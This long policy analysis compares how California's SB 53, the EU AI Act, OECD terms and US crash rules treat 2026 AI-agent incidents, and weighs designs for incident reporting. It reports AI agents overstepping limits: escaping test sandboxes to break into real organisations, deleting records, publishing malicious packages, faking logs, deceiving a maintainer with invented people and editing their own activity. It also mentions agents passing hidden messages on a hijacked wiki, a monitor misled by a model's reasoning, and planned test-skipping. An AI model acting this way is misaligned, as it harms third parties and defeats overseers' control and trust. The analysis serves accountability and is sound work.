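California officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the intrusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their evidence about the faked logs later that month. In September a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

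Reuters quoted an official on 31 July as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the European Commission about their incidents before they became public (Foo, 2026). The official left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally. Such a briefing isn't necessarily a serious incident report, and the Commission hasn't publicly confirmed receiving an Article 55 report about the Hugging Face intrusion.

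A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI also spoke to law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI promised to share its technical report with unnamed "relevant government authorities", according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

A group of states wrote to OpenAI in August to demand transparency and an end to the testing that had led to the intrusion. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena on 21 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

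California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), Bonta called the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of failing to provide detailed information about dozens of other incidents. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. California therefore holds both that OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion and that it should pay penalties for letting it happen. These positions are compatible because a reporting threshold doesn't determine whether a company behaved lawfully. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

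### The incidents in Anthropic's test records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The prompts said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open through a misunderstanding.

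The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. It reached two of the three organisations before publication, and neither had noticed anything.

The consequences varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
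- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the review had missed a batch of records containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator-level access to an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model used up its computing budget. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

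In its later assessment, Anthropic also revised its account of the first three incidents. It disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records as well as downloading user data in bulk. In July Anthropic had thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but it now concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. This change doesn't affect the OECD classification, because the definition covers harm from a system's development or use as well as from malfunctions. All four events were AI incidents, since each involved unauthorised access to systems or data.

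The Code of Practice raises the same question here as in the Hugging Face case, because each event was a cybersecurity breach but none clearly caused one of the four harms. The downloaded user data might matter, because if it belonged to people in the EU, the download could have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. In draft guidance, the European Commission says providers of high-risk systems should report such breaches only when they happen on a large scale, but the guidance expressly excludes reports under Article 55. A model provider therefore can't assume that several hundred rows are too few to report.

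The deception trigger in California's SB 53 doesn't apply because Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. Nobody was injured either. Mythos 5 comes closest to an exception. It kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic found weak evidence that such statements did not always match the model's internal state. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads the models' reasoning, those statements led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. But the trigger applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight.

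Anthropic told the European Commission about the first three incidents before publishing them. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover them. There is no public record of a report to California about any of the four incidents, or of a report to the EU about the fourth. California keeps incident reports confidential, so Anthropic may have filed one there.

### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had a similar problem in the same month. It was comparing two simulated networks by having agents attack them, and it deliberately gave the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

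In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August.

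AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so this was an AI hazard under the OECD's definition. It was also a near miss, even under a strict definition, because a person outside the system stopped the code. AISI acknowledged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

In its first account, AISI couldn't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the limits of the test. But agents also went beyond those limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. On 23 October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack.

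California wouldn't require a report because its deception trigger covers only lies to the model's developer, and Mythos 5 lied to a maintainer. The EU's duty for model providers doesn't apply because no harm followed, and a failed attack is hard to describe as a serious cybersecurity breach. At most, Anthropic might have to update its Model Report.

AISI, a public authority, knew about the incident from the start because it was running the test. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted other people the agents had affected. There is no public record of a report to California or the EU AI Office.

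### Whether events during testing are reportable

Some accounts of the Hugging Face case suggest that SB 53 does not cover anything that happens in an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local described reportable incidents as those occurring outside an evaluation.

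The exception applies only to the deception trigger, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit that behaviour. If an agent escaped from a test and disabled a hospital's systems, and a patient died as a result, the developer might well have to report a loss of control that caused death, even though it happened during a test.

The exception probably doesn't cover any of the three testing cases. Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skills, not to see whether agents would deceive the company or attack a real business. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's and AISI's tests. If these events fall outside SB 53, it is because of the other conditions in the deception trigger.

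The exception could matter more in future, because developers are now designing tests for these failures. Anthropic has added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will exceed its limits. If a model in such a test deceived Anthropic and got into a real system, the company could argue that it had designed the test to elicit that behavior. The argument would be weak if the test was meant to elicit deception only inside a simulation, but the statute doesn't address evaluations that end up affecting real systems.

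California might still learn of some testing events from large developers' regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes these summaries. It isn't public whether any of them mentioned the July incidents.

EU law has no specific exception for evaluations, but whether the model was on the market may matter. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act begin when a provider places a model on the market. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was never placed on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a model is placed on the market.

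There are still two arguments for a duty to report. First, the recital refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", though a recital can't override an article. Second, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the intrusion, and Arnold and Llerena describe only the other model as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI couldn't rely on the exclusion for that model's part in the intrusion.

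Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify. They happened in the kind of evaluation Anthropic runs before releasing a model, but at least two of the models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, later became products. The AI Act doesn't say whether releasing a model creates a duty to report what the model did before release. A provider could reasonably send a report to be safe. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

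OpenAI did file an EU report about a different event. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Commission then said that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, but wouldn't say when. It isn't known which obligation OpenAI was fulfilling, and The Next Web notes that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The filing shows that a company may report such an event when the law is unclear, but it doesn't establish that such events are reportable.

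### How the failures came to light

None of the five failures is known to have injured anyone. The victims lost data, privacy or working time, or suffered damage to their reputations. The OECD's terms easily cover such losses, but the harm triggers in California and the EU mostly don't. The Code's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches is the clearest route to a report in these cases.

In three of the five cases, those affected noticed first: Lemkin, the matplotlib maintainer and Hugging Face. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records, and only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. The fourth had gone unnoticed for about seven months. AISI caught its agents while they were still running, but through general security monitoring rather than monitoring of the test itself. None of the five cases became public because of a reporting duty.

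Two of the cases listed separately in the table may also reflect the same problem. Mythos 5 published malicious code in Anthropic's evaluation and submitted malicious code to another project in AISI's. An authority that grouped events by root cause would have to decide whether the same tendency in the model explained both. Anthropic looked for the origin of the model's biased reasoning in the first case but couldn't identify a single cause.

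The table gives the verdict for each case under the law as it stands in December 2026, with the fact that decides it.

| Case | OECD terms | Article 73 | Article 55 and the Code | SB 53 | Publicly known contact with authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a database, July 2025 | Incident: the user lost data, though only temporarily | No: not a high-risk use | Probably not: a temporary loss is unlikely to be serious harm to property | No: no injury, and the agent misled a user | None |
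| Agent attacks a maintainer, 2026 | Probably an incident: possible harm to his rights or mental health | No: not a high-risk use | No deadline has started: nobody has identified the model | No: no injury and no known deception of a developer | None |
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face's systems, July 2026 | Incident: harm to another company's property | No: not a high-risk use | Unclear: depends on the five-day rule and on whether a model was on the market | No, according to the state; arguable, because agents faked logs | Hugging Face told law enforcement; OpenAI briefed the European Commission and spoke to law enforcement |
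| Four incidents in Anthropic's evaluations, January to July 2026 | Incidents: unauthorised access to real systems and data | No: not a high-risk use | Unclear: same questions, plus possible breaches of data protection law | No: no injury, and the models hid nothing | Anthropic briefed the European Commission on the first three; nothing public on the fourth |
| Mythos 5 submits malicious code in AISI's test, July 2026 | Hazard: a maintainer refused the code | No: not a high-risk use | No: no harm and no successful breach | No: the model deceived a maintainer, not its developer | AISI is itself a government body; no known report to California or the EU |

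## How thresholds shape what labs, deployers and regulators learn

A reporting law can influence a company long before the company files a report. Sidhu and colleagues argue that the definition of an incident affects what companies monitor and investigate as well as what they report. If the law requires companies to report only injuries, for example, a company has a legal reason to monitor for injuries but not for deleted files, and its engineers will tend to fix the problems that monitoring detects.

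The AI rules are too new to test directly how reporting thresholds affect what labs, deployers and regulators learn. The nearest evidence comes from a catalogue of agent failures that became public by many routes, and from American crash-reporting rules for automated cars, which became narrower in 2025.

### What a catalogue of public failures can show

*The Agent Incident Registry* draws on 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and press reports. It includes an event only if a supporting page could be retrieved and had a quotable sentence establishing what happened. The search produced 602 candidates, not counting 52 leads that failed this test. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, covering disclosures from 2022 to early September 2026.

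One record can cover a single event, a vulnerability or a whole campaign, however many people it affected. A malicious add-on that hijacks agents at 500 companies gets one record, the same as an agent that deletes one customer's database.

In 336 of the records, a system built on generative AI took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm, meaning that a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. It would be easy to conclude that about a quarter of agent failures cause harm. But the share depends almost entirely on how the events became public:

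| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or misuse in real use | 56 | 44 | 79% |
| An agent failed with no attacker involved | 38 | 34 | 89% |
| Someone disclosed a vulnerability | 164 | 2 | 1% |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 78 | 1 | 1% |

Researchers usually publish a flaw before it hurts anyone, while a failure with no attacker usually becomes public because it hurt someone. If researchers had published twice as many flaws and demonstrations, and 1% of them had still involved harm, the overall share of cases involving harm would have been about 15%, even though agents would have been no safer.

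The figure also depends on a few prolific publishers. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. The share with realised harm rises to 31% without that site, and to 40% without the ten largest sources. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the catalogue's website, warns that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". The catalogue also doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

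The same problem affects comparisons within the catalogue. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Autonomy looks more dangerous in these figures partly because researchers' disclosures and demonstrations account for 76 of the 83 records about assistants but fewer than half of those about fully autonomous agents. When the compilers adjusted the full catalogue for this difference, the shares became 42% and 45%.

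The gaps in the records may be more useful to regulators than the percentages. In 390 of the 487 cases, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held. The compilers couldn't establish how much tool access the agent had in any of the cases, and they found too little information about financial loss and reversibility to analyse either. Many of the reporting thresholds depend on these facts, so an authority that relied on public accounts often couldn't tell whether an event met its threshold.

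The compilers work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they disclose this conflict of interest. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree.

### Failures that a test for attacks will miss

The compilers also compared the catalogue with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for prompt injection. Each case pairs one of 17 tools that a user might give an agent with one of 62 attacks. In every case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in the information the tool returns. For example, a product review might tell the agent to send the user's address to a stranger.

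None of these cases covers the catalogue's 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as the Replit agent's deletion of a database. The gap is smaller than 92, because 44 of those failures involve physical machines, such as vehicles, that don't use generative AI and that InjecAgent could never have covered. Nor is the gap a flaw in InjecAgent, which was designed to test attacks. Other tests, such as Gray Swan's, do measure misbehaviour that nobody provoked.

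The comparison supports a modest version of Sidhu and colleagues' argument. A company that counts only successful attacks as agent failures could pass all 1,054 tests and still sell an agent that deletes customers' files.

### What happened when US crash reporting narrowed

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance or automated driving systems. Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steer and control speed while a human driver keeps watch. Automated driving systems do all the driving, at least in some conditions. The company must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so nobody has to decide first whether the system was to blame.

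NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the rules from 16 June 2025. These are the main differences, including some that NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain:

| Event | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Either system: a death, a trip to hospital, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day, then an update within ten | Report within five days |
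| Driver assistance: a tow truck removes a vehicle, but nothing more serious happens | Report within five days | No report |
| Automated driving: a tow truck removes a vehicle | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Automated driving: another vehicle hits the automated one and causes damage of $1,000 or less, with nothing more serious | Report | No report |
| A month with no crashes | Report confirming this | No report |

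Before the change, people expected it to remove roughly a tenth of driver-assistance crash reports. An Associated Press review in Carrier Management (2025) counted 1,040 driver-assistance crashes in the previous 12 months, more than 800 of them involving Teslas. NHTSA responded that only 8% of reported crashes had qualified solely because of a tow truck. *Tesla won't have to report as many Level 2 crashes* (Hawkins, 2025) cited a safety group's count of 240 among the 2,030 crashes that Tesla had reported since 2021, or 12%.

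The number of reports seems to have risen sharply. NHTSA estimated in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would receive about 3,704 initial reports on driver assistance a year, which it found consistent with what it had received under the new rules. That is more than three times the Associated Press's earlier count, though the two figures aren't perfectly comparable because the Associated Press counted crashes and NHTSA counted reports. Companies had also sometimes put crashes in the wrong category under the old rules.

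A narrower rule can't have made more crashes qualify, so something else must have changed. NHTSA points to the growing number of cars with these systems and drivers' greater willingness to use them. Fully automated driving also grew quickly. According to industry estimates in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), autonomous vehicles had driven a total of 70 million miles in the United States by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025.

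The amendment is therefore a poor natural experiment. Losing 8% of 1,040 reports would mean about 83 fewer a year, which growth on this scale would easily hide. Nobody can measure the loss directly either, because companies no longer have to report those crashes. Even the old data was incomplete, since the tow-truck column was mostly blank.

Reporting thresholds can hide patterns of small crashes. If a driverless taxi brakes for a shadow and the car behind bumps it, causing $600 of damage, the company no longer has to report the crash. One such crash hardly matters, but 200 of them would suggest a fault in the braking software. NHTSA acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the automated vehicle is standing still, but it relies on more serious crashes, complaints and media reports to reveal such problems.

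### A duty that depends on knowing

The crash rules are also a more direct test of whether a reporting duty makes companies collect better data. A company has to report a crash only if it has "notice" of it, meaning it has received information about the crash from any source. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that this lets a manufacturer avoid reports by not collecting data from its cars.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system and found that Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system. But Ford had never designed this collection to meet the reporting rules, and the cars didn't transmit crash data. Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the second after a month, when investigators contacted the company.

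The duty to report had existed for years by then, but it had not led Ford to build a way to find out about crashes. This is evidence against the strong claim that a definition determines what companies log. Companies also need a reason to look for incidents. NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with these systems to notify their manufacturer of reportable crashes. NHTSA has kept the existing definition of notice, which it points out already covers complaints, lawsuits and news reports as well as data from cars.

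Companies that look for incidents can appear more dangerous as a result. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer with advanced data collection may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. Tesla filed 86% of the reports on driver assistance between 2021 and spring 2025, but this can't show that its cars were more likely to crash than Ford's. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, and it has declined to add that requirement because it uses the reports to find defects rather than to rank companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction because a count of incidents reflects both how a system behaves and how much people use it.

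Both problems apply to AI agents. Deadlines under the EU's Code of Practice and California's law start only once a provider knows of an event, so a provider that never reviews its agents' activity will have less to report than one that reviews it every night. As with aviation's near-miss reports, readers can't tell from the counts which agent is more dangerous.

Compliance with reporting rules would be harder to check for AI agents than for car crashes. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, so NHTSA can check whether companies are reporting what they should. If an agent quietly cancels an appointment, there may be no trace of it outside the companies' own records.

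### Who sees the failure and who gains from reporting it

Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to book repairs, and the agent cancels a tenant's boiler repair, leaving her without heating for five days in January. The provider may be able to see what the agent did for every landlord that uses it, but it may never learn that a tenant was cold. Gomez and colleagues describe a more serious version of this gap between seeing a danger and seeing the harm. The housing association knows about the tenant, but it can't inspect the model or tell whether other landlords' agents have cancelled repairs too.

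Each company could sensibly decide that it has nothing to report. The association sees one mistake, which it has already corrected, and the provider sees thousands of cancellations, most of them correct.

The provider also has the least to gain from a report. It can investigate its own agent without telling anyone, so the benefits of reporting go mostly to other companies and the public. Reporting also takes up the provider's staff time and may lead to an investigation or drive customers away.

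Lawsuits make this worse. Pustozerova and colleagues, whose study of security reports about agents drew on contributions from 23 experts, point out that nobody has settled what such reports are for. A report that helps engineers reproduce a failure could also help a court decide who is liable. The provider's lawyers will therefore prefer a short report, even though an engineer at another company would want a long one. California exempts its reports from the public records law, but the tenant's lawyer can still ask a court for the provider's internal records.

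Protecting trade secrets is another reason to report less. A detailed account of an agent's failure might reveal its instructions, its tools and how they fit together. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately cause an incident to force the victim to disclose confidential information. Publishing only totals doesn't fully solve this. If an authority announces that it received six reports about repair agents, a competitor that filed five of them knows that someone else filed the sixth. Still, the experts don't regard under-reporting as inevitable, because European aviation law combines a duty to report with protection for the people who do.

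Fines can raise the cost of not reporting. An American carmaker that fails to report a crash properly risks fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and about $139 million for a related series of violations. But a fine deters only if the authority has some chance of discovering the unreported event. With AI agents, discovery may depend on whether a customer complains publicly or an employee speaks up.

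### The case for a narrow threshold

Thresholds that are too low also cause problems, and the best evidence comes from NHTSA. Under its old rules, several companies often reported the same crash. NHTSA found that the duplicates had little value for investigations and sometimes caused confusion, because staff couldn't immediately tell that they already knew about the crash. Companies also had to keep people available at weekends to meet the one-day deadline, although NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days.

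NHTSA also concluded from thousands of reports that minor "fender bender" crashes were less likely to give it anything to act on. It rejected a proposal to require reports of near misses because this would increase the burden on companies. It estimates that the changes, together with companies' greater experience, cut the time spent on reporting from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Spending less time on trivial events should leave officials and engineers more time for serious ones.

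This argument is reasonable, but NHTSA hasn't published how often each kind of report led to an investigation or a recall. Severe crashes may also have informed more investigations partly because officials looked at them first. A fault that appears only across many small crashes would be hard to find in any single report, so single reports of small crashes would naturally seem unhelpful.

The rules that NHTSA calls streamlined are still very broad compared with the AI laws. They require a report if an airbag goes off or if a crash involving a driverless car causes $1,001 of damage. The property damage threshold in California's AI law is about a million times higher. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year from about 110 companies. Its experience supports excluding duplicates and the least serious events, but not waiting for a catastrophe before requiring a report.

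### Which records explain a failure

Suppose the housing association does report the cancelled repair, and an investigator wants to know why it happened. Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes into three groups, each of which requires different records:

| Group of causes | What might have happened | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| System factors: how the provider trained and built the agent | The provider's instructions told the agent to close duplicate requests, and it treated the tenant's second message as a duplicate | The instructions, the surrounding software and documents about training |
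| Contextual factors: the task, tools and information the agent had at the time | The booking tool was overloaded and returned an empty calendar | The tool's version, responses and error messages |
| Cognitive errors: mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent took "still not fixed" to mean that the boiler was fixed | The tenant's messages, the agent's written reasoning and its actions |

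The causes often combine. Ezell and colleagues regard cognitive errors as the closest to the incident, but think they arise from the other two groups. The agent might have misread the message because the surrounding software cut off its first half. An investigator who saw only the agent's actions would blame the model, and the provider might spend months retraining it instead of repairing a few lines of code.

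No single company is likely to hold all these records. The provider has the instructions, the association has the tenant's messages, and a third company may run the booking tool. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish what a report should contain from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it. This also reduces the risk to trade secrets and privacy, because companies don't have to send the authority the full record every time.

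An agent's written reasoning can be particularly valuable to investigators. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which it showed that an OpenAI agent planned to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. But they also cite evidence that penalising a model for such reasoning can teach it to hide what it is doing, so investigators should compare the reasoning with what the agent did.

Pustozerova and colleagues add records that matter when an attacker may have been involved. These include whose permissions the agent used for each action and a history of what it read from and wrote to its memory, since an attacker could have planted a false instruction there weeks earlier. If one agent delegated the cancellation to another, the records should also show which agent started it and the messages they exchanged.

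They also want companies to record both what an agent was allowed to do and what it did. The association's policy might require a clerk to approve every cancellation, but the clerk might have switched on automatic approval in December. Someone who read only the policy would think a person had checked each cancellation.

Even a complete log can be hard to understand. The log of an agent that uses a web browser might record a click at a point on the screen but not that the button there was labeled "Cancel repair". The log may also be false if the agent can edit it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing these records in a form that resists tampering.

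### Who notices, and whether the logs still exist

Someone has to notice a failure before any of these records can help. A company can't rely on automated monitors alone, since people reported 38.3% of the incidents in the cloud-service study that Sidhu and colleagues cite. The study covered failures of running services, so the share for agents could differ. The study also can't include incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

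Monitors can miss failures in which the software works normally. A crash in the booking system can set off an alarm within seconds, but when the agent cancels the wrong repair, the log shows a successful cancellation. The company may first learn of the mistake when the tenant calls. A company that makes such calls difficult will therefore learn less about its agent and have fewer incidents to report.

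Complaints can take much longer to arrive than alarms, so it matters how long companies keep their logs. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum will apply only to high-risk systems, so the Act sets no minimum for most agents. Even six months may be too short. Anthropic found the fourth incident in its test records about seven months after it happened, and could do so only because it had kept them.

Keeping all logs for years raises a privacy problem, because they would contain the tenant's address and perhaps details of her health. Pustozerova and colleagues note that extensive logging conflicts with the principle in data protection law that companies should keep no more personal data than they need. A reporting duty can help by giving a company a specific reason to keep the records of one event while deleting the rest. If the event falls below the threshold, the company may delete those records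 on schedule, before anyone discovers that the same thing happened to a hundred other tenants.

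## Proposals that sort events into several kinds of report

To hold companies accountable, authorities need incident reports that companies can't refuse to make. They also want to learn from frank accounts of many smaller failures, which companies are reluctant to give to anyone who can fine them. Several proposals therefore sort events into mandatory reports, voluntary reports and, less often, statistics, instead of setting a single reporting threshold.

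An invented case makes the proposals easier to compare. A caterer uses an AI agent to plan school lunches, order ingredients and bill parents. Another 299 caterers use the same agent, and each serves 2,000 lunches a day. Four things go wrong:

- The agent orders 40 white rolls instead of brown ones.
- The agent wants a pupil's dietary details, finds a password in an old e-mail and tries to log in to the school's medical records. The school's security software blocks it.
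- After an update, the agent charges parents 10 cents too much for every lunch. Each caterer overcharges by €200 a day, and together they overcharge by €60,000.
- The agent replaces a sauce with one that contains peanuts and doesn't update the allergy list. A pupil dies.

### What other industries do

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each reporting system by seven design choices. The table shows these choices for California's SB 53 and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

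| Design choice | Options | SB 53 | NASA's aviation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Some of both | Learning |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, workers, users, victims, governments and others | Frontier developers report to a state emergency office; the public may too | Pilots and other aviation workers report to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security | Safety |
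| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Harm, plus one kind of deception | Hazards and near misses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential, and NASA removes identifying details |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing with other authorities and a yearly summary | Safety warnings, and generally no enforcement |

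Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both goals, because each goal calls for different choices. Suppose reporting the blocked login is voluntary for the caterer's kitchen manager. She probably won't report it if her report goes to an inspector who can fine the company. Wei and Heim conclude that a government with both goals may need several systems, such as a confidential one for learning and another for citizens' complaints that can lead to audits.

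Mandatory reporting in these industries mostly covers severe harm, such as aircraft accidents and hospital deaths. There is some evidence that it changes how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a study of American states that required companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the attorney general. Identity theft complaints in those states fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

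But severe harm is rare, and the people who know about smaller failures are spread across many organisations, where voluntary reporting systems can reach them. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including flight attendants and airport staff. An equivalent for AI agents might have one form for developers, another for deployers and a much shorter one for parents who notice something odd on a bill.

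Regulators usually receive the mandatory reports, and can act on complaints from the public. Reports meant for learning usually go to agencies with no power to punish, since people trust these agencies more. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to solicit reports that would make it look bad. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a confidential national hub for AI incidents, probably run by the standards agency NIST, would fit this pattern.

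However, a trusted recipient isn't enough to get companies to take part. NASA also runs the railway reporting system, which few companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting and didn't weigh the costs against the benefits. Their study is therefore better evidence of how such systems are usually built than of how much each design choice improves safety.

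### CSET's hybrid scheme

The best-known proposal for AI comes from Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET. They want three kinds of report, all of which go to an independent outside body:

- Mandatory reports, which companies must make about the incidents that regulations specify.
- Voluntary reports, which companies and professionals may make about events outside those regulations.
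- Citizen reports, which members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups may make.

A central authority would set the minimum information each report must include, and individual agencies could require more. Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. CSET argues that such an agency could uncover facts unknown when the first report arrives.

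Their main evidence against relying on voluntary reporting comes from hospitals in New York. Between 1998 and 2003, the state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state. The two systems may not have covered the same events, since the voluntary one was for death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of a 63-fold difference.

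The evidence that mandatory reports made patients safer is weaker. Hospitals adopted new procedures based on the reports, and operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, the fall could easily be due to chance.

In their 2025 paper, Dixon and Frase put near misses in the mandatory category. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction. They argue that a near miss differs from an incident only in its outcome and can reveal what prevented the harm. They would make reporting voluntary for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that haven't yet led to an event. An engineer who notices that the catering agent has access to old passwords has found a hazard, which becomes a near miss once the agent tries one at the school.

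The New York figures are a better argument for mandatory reporting than this resemblance, because they suggest how much a voluntary system might miss. The Future Society reached the opposite conclusion. Caroline Jeanmarie told Bloomberg Government that companies should have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while reporting near misses and operational failures could be voluntary.

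These positions may differ less than they appear to. Wei and Heim say that near-miss reporting is usually voluntary but could be mandatory. An authority could fine the caterer for hiding the blocked login and still promise not to fine it for the login itself.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance's draft

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a reporting system for AI agents called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the draft proposal as a way to learn confidentially from security incidents and near misses, without focusing on blame or enforcement. Joining SAFE would be voluntary, but members would agree to report certain events.

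Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the main ones. Members would report an AI system that:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised.

They would also report certain near misses. The draft doesn't sort events into mandatory and voluntary reports. It sets several stages of disclosure, each with its own deadline:

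| What members would do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days |
| Publish preliminary facts, when appropriate | 30 days |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive adds a 72-hour limit for telling customers that their data may have been exposed. The delay before publication makes sense for security incidents because describing an unfixed flaw publicly could help other attackers.

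This definition is much easier to apply to the failures of July 2026 than California's. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, so the intrusion would qualify even if nobody was hurt and the agents deceived no one. Anthropic's four incidents would also qualify, even though some of its models believed they were in a simulation, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

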